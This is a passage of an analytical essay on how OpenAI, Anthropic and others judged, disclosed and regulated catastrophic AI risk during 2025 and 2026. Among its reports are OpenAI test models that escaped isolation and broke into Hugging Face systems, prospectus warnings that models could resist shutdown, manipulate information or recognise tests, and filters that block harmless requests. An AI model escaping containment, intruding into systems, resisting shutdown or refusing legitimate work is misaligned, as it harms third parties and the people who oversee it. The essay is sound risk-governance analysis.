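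No test can rule anything out completely, so "cannot rule out" has to mean that the chance is above some level. Neither company published that level or its estimate of the chance that its model had the ability. The classification would be a planning case if that chance were 3%, but close to a forecast if it were 60%. Someone who read that Anthropic had switched on its strongest safeguards could not tell which it was.

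A year later, OpenAI used the same phrase about a more serious threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

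OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, which the company had assumed as a precaution 25 days earlier. OpenAI still planned to release the model, with limited access to its cyber abilities, because it judged the safeguards good enough, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*.

This case shows an advantage of announcing precautionary classifications early. The public heard about the possibility within a day of OpenAI's decision, so the September finding did not expose a belief the company had been hiding. One case can't show how often such classifications turn out to be right.

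### The danger inside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI's framework required safeguards for High models before release, but these models did their damage during a test. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. British pandemic planners had made a similar mistake when they prepared mainly for influenza.

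For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models meant for release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company also extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Setting that limit required an assumption about how much harm a model could do in half an hour, which OpenAI has not explained.

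OpenAI promised to revise its framework to cover training and release together. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI had also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

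### A threshold crossed on expectation

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because the company fears that faster research could bring on every other danger before safeguards are ready. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

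"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, again concluded that the threshold had not been met, though SiliconANGLE quoted the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

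METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then examined Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In a longer study published with the review, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the estimate's range as about 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

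METR's central estimate was at Anthropic's threshold, with a wide margin of error on both sides. A company that waited for its central estimate to pass the threshold would have faced roughly even odds that the threshold had already been crossed. Acting as soon as it could not rule out a doubling would have meant acting earlier.

On 9 November, Anthropic published a report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it declared the threshold met in a filing for investors. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this declaration on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

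With Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that a finished model already had a certain ability. This time it predicted an acceleration and applied the rule before the acceleration had fully happened. That is closer to planning for a forecast than for a worst case, and it gives the company more time to strengthen its security.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in a post that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days in the same post and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

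### The worst that someone could do with a published model

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and alter the model. The developer then can't monitor users, block them or take the model back. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes this work.

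OpenAI researchers assumed that an attacker would have expert knowledge, good training equipment and plenty of computing power, and would train gpt-oss specifically for harmful work. They then acted as the attacker by training versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and ran the company's usual tests for dangerous abilities on those versions.

The altered versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights were private and which the company had rated below High. Gpt-oss might have raised biological capabilities slightly beyond those of other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

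The study is an unusually clear planning case because readers know what kind of attacker it covers and can argue that a stronger one is plausible. The comparison with other open models is a weaker basis for a decision, because the danger can keep growing even if each release adds only a little to what people can already download. A published model also stays available for years while methods of altering it improve, so a test using 2025 methods can't establish how dangerous it will be later.

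Since then, people have used open-weight models in real attacks. Curi (2026), in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker also asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding somewhere to sell the data. According to Curi, industry planners think the number of harmful models already in circulation would make it harder for a government to shut AI down after a disaster.

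### Rehearsing a large incident

Curi mainly describes how executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are privately preparing for such a disaster. They think the most likely one is a cyber attack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin when AI agents escape from a company's test environment, or when a criminal finds an unexpected use for a model already on sale.

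An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. But Curi reports that many top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, and that many insiders expected one within six to 12 months. These insiders are forecasting an event that the spokesperson described only as a scenario to plan for. If a company's leaders expect an incident, the company over-reassures the public by calling it one possibility among many.

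According to Curi, the planning concentrates on educating members of Congress because the companies want to shape the laws that politicians turn to after a catastrophe. The companies may be right that legislators will act quickly and know little about AI. But hospitals and water companies would need different information from an exercise, such as how many days of disruption to prepare for and whom to call at the developer to get a model shut off. The companies rehearse in private, so outsiders can't use the exercises to set their own planning assumptions. Academic researchers are freer to publish, and Harvard's Belfer Center has studied a terrorist attack that AI makes possible.

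### Where a probability could come from

Well-known figures in AI have given very different probabilities of disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Amodei and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

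The numbers are also for different events. Amodei's is for a "catastrophic outcome", and people disagree about what counts as one. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses a threshold of dozens of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. Someone could give a probability of 50% for the mildest of these and 1% for the worst without contradicting themselves.

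A Delphi study is a more careful way to collect opinions. Experts answer the same precisely worded questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This keeps a famous or forceful person from swaying the group. In 2026, researchers ran a Delphi study of AI risk with 272 experts. A panel that large can show how far specialists agree, but many of them have read the same papers and talked to the same people, so their answers provide much less evidence than 272 independent observations would.

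Risk modelling breaks the question into smaller ones, as the National Academies' committee recommended for nuclear war. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into hospital computers. They get in 5% of the time, and a tenth of the break-ins shut a hospital down for a week, which makes five shutdowns a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, there will be

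2,000 × 0.08 × 0.10 = 16 shutdowns.

Planners can use the model to see where a safeguard would help. Halving the success rate would prevent eight shutdowns. Halving the share of break-ins that shut a hospital down would prevent the same number, and hospitals could do that themselves with better backups. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has published risk models that break cyber attacks into steps like these.

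The result is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. If AI might leave the number of attempts at 100 or quadruple it, and between 5% and 15% of attempts might succeed, the forecast ranges from five shutdowns to 60. Experts could narrow some of these ranges using police and insurers' records of cyber attacks, but there are almost no cases to draw on for a pandemic that someone starts deliberately with help from AI.

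Flood and mortality estimates rest on much stronger evidence than estimates of AI risk. Actuaries have data on millions of deaths, and the National Hurricane Center can compare its old forecasts with what the storms did. No AI catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 has occurred, so nobody knows which experts are good at predicting one. Attackers, unlike rivers, also change their methods when defences improve. Developers replace their models every few months, so an estimate made in the spring may describe systems that few people still use in the autumn.

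Anthropic's August *Risk Report* uses words to express how likely many of its conclusions are. For example, the company concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe harmful tendencies that affect their behaviour everywhere and that testers have not noticed. It gives four separate arguments for this, each supporting only the weaker conclusion that such tendencies are "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

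Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a one in five chance of wrongly reassuring the company. If they are independent, the chance that all four are wrong together is about one in 600. If they share a weakness, the chance could be almost one in five. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could be a shared weakness. A developer that wrongly assumes its errors are independent will become too confident, whereas combining estimates made the hospital plan too cautious.

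### Promises that depend on rivals

Critics say the frameworks commit the companies to very little. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's 2023 policy was to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

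In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations, neither of which is an ordinary close race with competitors. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse than theirs.

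According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised Anthropic for this change, among others. OpenAI drew similar complaints when Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the new framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

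Anthropic replies that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the newest models. OpenAI allows itself the exception only if it confirms that the risks have changed, publicly admits that it is relaxing its rules, and keeps its safeguards stricter than its rival's.

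The argument about rivals has some force, but every company in a race can make it about the others. Anthropic has reduced the temptation to use it a little by requiring its board and an independent trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on a comparison with rivals. It has also promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as risky.

Amodei answered Calvin by listing costly steps the company had taken, including very strict filtering of biology questions and a delay to the release of its Mythos model. The pauses at both companies in 2026 support this defence, since they slowed work worth a great deal of money. They suggest that the companies sometimes do more than their frameworks require. But unlike a binding promise, a voluntary pause this year gives the public no assurance about next year.

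### Thresholds the developer can move

Anthropic has changed its thresholds and safeguards several times. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 it decided that steady progress would not cross its AI research threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Both changes made the rules easier to satisfy.

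Anthropic gave reasons for each change. It thought that few employees could steal the weights and that attackers were more likely to get around the safeguards than to steal the model. It said the research threshold was meant to catch a runaway acceleration, not steady progress. These are fair points, and Anthropic records every change in a public log. It declared the revised threshold met four months later, so the revision did not let it avoid the issue for long.

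Still, a company that changes a rule shortly before it applies will seem to be avoiding it, whatever its reasons. If a model is already in testing, developers could prevent much of this suspicion by judging it under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

### No stated limit on risk

Anthropic's policy aims to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low" and to make sure that the benefits of its models exceed their downsides. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but it has no equivalent of the one-in-200 rule for European insurers.

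Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify which tests or safeguards will be needed, and that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid, though it concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. These are good reasons not to prescribe particular tests, but weaker reasons not to name a tolerable level of risk, which a company can do without knowing how it will measure the risk. METR and Anthropic agree that the risk from the July models was low, but they disagree a great deal if one means a 1 in 100 chance and the other means 1 in 100,000.

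Outside reviewers are also limited by what they may publish. Anthropic removed a lot from METR's longer study. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would help others go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material, so readers can at least know where they have to take METR's word.

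Anthropic also publishes safety goals with dates so that people can see whether it meets them. It set a target of January 2027 for building a system that finds weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters as effectively as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October 2026. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal, but outsiders can check a goal that specific much more easily than a promise to keep risk low.

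### When precaution withholds a useful tool

Users complain that safeguards block harmless requests. A biologist studying vaccines asks many of the same questions as someone planning an attack, and a company testing its own network needs to find the flaws that a criminal would exploit. If people have ten million harmless conversations about biology with a model each week and a filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000, it blocks 10,000 harmless conversations a week, perhaps to stop a handful of dangerous ones. If the model doesn't have the ability that the filter is meant to guard against, this inconvenience prevents no harm.

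Withholding a model can also make people less safe. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them. If it keeps such a model from a hospital's security staff while criminals use a slightly weaker one that anyone can download, the hospital may be worse off than if both had the better model.

The developers vary access instead of choosing one level of caution for everyone. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, and OpenAI limits access to Astra's cyber abilities. This makes caution less burdensome, but the companies then have to decide whom to trust. Independent researchers and small hospitals may need the help more than large firms and well-known universities, but they have a harder time proving who they are.

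## What AI developers tell the public, investors and governments

BP and the Japanese government described milder risks to the public than their own staff had described internally, but AI developers often do the opposite. In 2026 their executives and researchers publicly described disasters far worse than anything in a national risk register, and one company included such a warning in the document it used to sell its shares. The same companies also sounded calm at times, depending on the audience and on whether they were discussing a product already on sale or a future one.

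### One company, several audiences

Anthropic's mildest statements are about models that people already use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's summer 2025 models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sounds more worried about what comes next. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he set out the dangers but warned against "doomerism", which includes the belief that doom is inevitable. He thought the odds were good if people acted carefully. By September he was more urgent, writing in another essay, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in CNA's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'*, 2026).

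Ten days after that essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The release did not break a promise, because Amodei had explained that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, not halting progress (The Indian Express, 2026, *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*). But anyone who saw both announcements would have struggled to tell how urgent he thought the danger was.

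OpenAI's statements also varied widely. In June 2026 it promised a personal AI for every person on Earth and argued that society could make AI safe, as it had made cars safer with seat belts and speed limits. It also predicted that AI systems could largely design and train their successors by March 2028, and treated this as a goal, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*.

Three months later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, called a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes both.

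The most practical message went to organisations that criminals might attack. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that hospitals, water plants and others had only months to prepare for cyber attacks that use AI, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter was more specific than most of the other statements about the danger, the likely targets and the time left to prepare.

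Most of these statements can be true together, because a company can consider its current models fairly safe and still fear the ones it will build in two years. People who hear only one statement may not realise which models it is about.

### What each probability covers

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and posted a warning on X. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two senior colleagues publicly agreed: Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, and Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes all three, but only Hubinger gave a probability.

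News reports soon listed Hubinger's number beside older ones, including in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. They are not estimates of the same thing:

| Person | Probability | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade |
| Jacob Coxon | None | AI "could kill us all" | By the end of the decade |
| Samuel Marks | None | Human extinction, or something similarly bad | Could happen in the next few years |
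| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None in Axios' account |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | None, but "I expect" it | Permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | If someone builds superintelligence without better alignment |

Christiano's statement is conditional, so someone could agree with it and still put the overall chance of disaster at 2% if they thought that nobody would build such a system or that better alignment would come first.

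Amodei's 25% covers the widest range of outcomes. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he gave the figure at a conference in September 2025 when asked about his "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The Washington Times (2026) described it as including severe job disruption and misuse as well as loss of control. His figure therefore doesn't show whether he considers extinction more or less likely than Hubinger does.

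He gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. This leaves no probability for a mediocre future, so he was probably dividing the possibilities into two rough groups. "Our odds are good" and "there is a one in four chance of disaster" both fairly describe his estimate, so the same belief can produce either a calm message or an alarming one.

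The numbers changed as people repeated them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade", as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026). That combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. If the danger were constant each year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030. The Indian Express reported that two Anthropic researchers had quit over a 10% chance of extinction, but only Coxon had quit, and the 10% was Hubinger's.

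Axios explains that inside an AI lab, a "10% risk" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public hears it as a safety engineer's estimate, like a one in ten chance that a new airliner will crash. A researcher who means "I don't know, but it is too likely to ignore" would do better to say that, and give the number as a rough guide.

### Anthropic's prospectus

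Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it has to file a registration statement with the SEC, the US securities regulator. The statement includes a prospectus, in which the company tells investors about its business and the risks it faces. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement.

In late September, Wang and Soni reported for Reuters on a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing that they had seen. About 80 of the 261 pages in its main body (31%) were about risks, compared with 48 about the business. The public version followed in October, with 93 pages of risks out of 335 (28%), according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Both shares were about double that in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer and used about 38 of 277 pages (14%) for risks.

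Page counts are weak evidence of candour, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. The wording is better evidence. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models could "resist shutdown", hide or manipulate information, and act in ways "resembling blackmail". It also warned that models may recognise when they are being tested, which makes their safety harder to judge, and that AI used to build new AI could pass on faults that are hard to find.

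Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. European insurers must be able to survive a year so bad that it has a one-in-200 chance of happening. Nobody has worked out what such a year would look like for an AI developer.

The passages that Reuters, CBS News and Mowshowitz quote from the filing give no likelihoods. They usually use "could", which is as true of a 0.1% chance as of a 25% one. Anthropic was more definite about the benefits, telling investors it believed that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" (quoted in Saini and Wang, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*).

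Commentators disagreed about how frank the warning was. *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, in Hindustan Times, called it "extraordinary" because it came from a company that intends to profit from the technology. Wang and Soni wrote that few companies, if any, had ever suggested to investors that their product could lead to human extinction. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

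The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the same document and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thought the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also thought Anthropic played down how much it would sacrifice for safety, because it presented slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do. A month later, however, Anthropic announced a 14-day wait that did not depend on its rivals.

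Both views are reasonable, because the filing is far more alarming than other companies' filings but much milder than what Anthropic's own staff say. American law requires the chief executive to sign a registration statement, so Amodei signed a warning that contained no number, a year after he had given a number to a conference audience.

This is less serious than what BP did, because Hubinger was speaking personally, Amodei's 25% covered more than extinction, and investors could easily find both statements. But someone who read only the prospectus would not learn that the head of alignment research put the chance of everyone dying within a decade at more than one in ten, or that he thought the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

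Anthropic still raised $81 billion from investors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. The shares sold at $83 and closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, as reported in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

The price doesn't show whether investors believed the warning. As Mowshowitz observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone, so a trader has no reason to price extinction into either. Investors care more about smaller failures. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times for *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* that the more immediate question was whether misbehaving models would stop AI companies from growing.

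### "Not treated as inevitable"

OpenAI made its mildest statement of the autumn in October, when it responded to the Axios report on how the industry rehearses for a disaster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, a spokesperson said the scenarios OpenAI's teams work through "are not treated as inevitable" and help the company prepare for different situations.

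The reply passes one check for a public statement by explaining what the scenarios are for. It fails most of the others, because it doesn't describe the event, say how likely it is or over what period, or tell anyone what to do. "Not inevitable" rules out only a probability of 100%, so it would be true of an event with a 90% chance, but most readers will take it to mean something much less likely.

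The company's other statements make this worse. Six weeks earlier OpenAI had signed the letter saying that hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare, and Axios reported that many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months. A hospital manager who read only the October reply might put off work that the letter would have led them to start at once.

A better answer, with invented figures, would be: "We think there is about a one in three chance that an AI-enabled cyber attack will interrupt power, water or banking for more than a day in the next year. We rehearse for a week-long interruption because hospitals would need help for that long, and we publish what they should ask us for." If OpenAI could not defend a number, it could at least have repeated the letter's warning.

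Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed the dangers of its models, soon after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. Other teams may well have taken over the work, but the spokesperson's reply used the word "preparedness" without saying who ran the exercises.

### The most likely year and the median year

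Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive cause the same confusion as the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, because the most likely date and the median date can be years apart.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI that can do all of a programmer's work an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030. The other 45% is spread over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, because no other year has a higher chance. The median is 2030, the year in which the total passes 50%. There is no mean, because "never" can't be averaged with a date. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while believing there is an 82% chance that such AI won't arrive that year.

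*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, became the best-known example. Its authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. In the scenario, AI takes over programming in early 2027 and far exceeds human abilities by the end of that year. In one of two endings, it later kills nearly everyone. The authors explained that 2027 was roughly their most likely year. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and some other authors' medians were later. But the title included only 2027, and many readers took that for the expected date.

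The group then moved its forecasts later, and afterwards earlier. Late in 2025 Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, and that December the group published a new model in which programming was fully automated about three years later than in the old one. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. In April, after faster progress than they had expected, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier.

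Critics who said in January that "AI 2027" had been proved wrong spoke too soon, since 2027 had not begun. The median forecast moved from 2028 to 2030 and back, as one would expect when people revise an uncertain forecast as evidence arrives. The mistake was putting the mode, the single most likely year, in the title. It resembles the mistake climate researchers made when they called RCP8.5 "business as usual".

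The worst case here is an early arrival, rather than a high number as with most dangers, so planners need a third date. If being unprepared is nine times as bad as preparing too soon, a government should be ready by the date when the chance that the AI has already arrived reaches 10%. In the invented forecast, that date falls during 2027. OpenAI has predicted such AI for March 2028, and preparations need to start earlier if the company is nearly sure it will arrive by then than if it thinks the chance is only even.

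### Marketing, self-interest and guesswork

Some critics think developers exaggerate the danger. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry, said both companies' talk of slowing down seemed like "pre-IPO marketing", according to The Star. President Donald Trump called the concerns "a hoax", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

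Coxon wrote in his resignation post that the warnings were not a marketing stunt and that executives who choose moderate words for the press express fear in private. Marks added that more senior employees are generally more worried. If the companies had invented the alarm for the public, one would expect executives to sound less worried in private than in public, and senior employees to be less worried than junior ones. But Coxon and Marks both wanted the public to believe them, and outsiders can rarely check what executives say in private.

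A sincere warning can also be good for business, because it implies that the technology is very powerful. Actions that hurt a company's business are therefore better evidence of what it believes than words are, although the motives for them can also be unclear. Altman cited safety when he ruled out selling OpenAI's shares in 2026, but according to CNA, the company was already considering a delay in June, when SpaceX's shares were falling after their listing. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei defends himself by saying that people can verify some of his claims now, while others will depend on the future.

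The opposite charge is that people with money at stake play down the danger. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI developers need, called the developers' fears a "distraction". The developers also have to reassure customers and investors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes how critics accuse them of either hypocrisy or marketing if they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI development.

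Some of the reassurance comes from people without an obvious stake. A Bloomberg editorial, published in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, argued that experts are far from agreeing that extinction is a serious prospect. It also attributed the recent escapes of AI agents to poor oversight and engineering flaws that companies know how to fix. This is a fair reason to doubt that the agents had mysterious new powers, but well-understood problems can still cause disasters. The reactors at Fukushima melted down because they lost electrical power, a danger engineers understood well.

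Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal, objects that the real danger is already here, in lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that the public can worry about both present and future dangers.

Another complaint is that the probabilities are guesses. Hinton has said this about such numbers in general, and Altman told Fortune that he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate. Breakthrough Journal adds that seemingly precise figures distract from how a disaster would happen. It criticises a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, which ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, though a war could still kill hundreds of millions. Judging AI safety by extinction alone would leave out some of the worst possible outcomes.

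Altman gave the best reply to the criticism that these estimates are guesses. He said that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", companies must avoid taking risks of that size. This is the cost-ratio argument again, and it works only against critics who accept that the chance of disaster is high enough to justify the precautions, which many don't. It also doesn't show which precautions to take, so Breakthrough Journal is right to ask how disaster would happen as well as how likely it is.

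Describing a risk in words instead of numbers still leaves guesswork. Before an international AI safety summit in 2023, the British government published a paper saying there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI. Government science experts called that outcome "highly unlikely", according to City AM's *No10*. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a chance of about 10% to 20%, the same range Hinton gave. The experts may have meant a far smaller chance, but readers could not tell.

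### What the law requires

Several laws now limit what developers can say about these dangers or require them to tell governments more than they tell the public:

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
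| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| The EU's AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
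| US securities law | Long established | Make no material misstatement to investors, and leave out nothing that makes a statement misleading | Investors' losses, plus SEC penalties |

Of these, SB 53 comes closest to banning over-reassurance. It prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its own models, or about how it manages that risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several dangers, such as expert help with a weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The ban also covers exaggeration, so a company that invented a danger to impress investors could break the law.

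The ban has large gaps. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect most honest forecasts. It also lets a developer say nothing about likelihood. The fine is tiny relative to a large developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or $1 million roughly every 16 minutes. By comparison, BP paid $525 million for misleading its investors.

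New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. To discourage such laws, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

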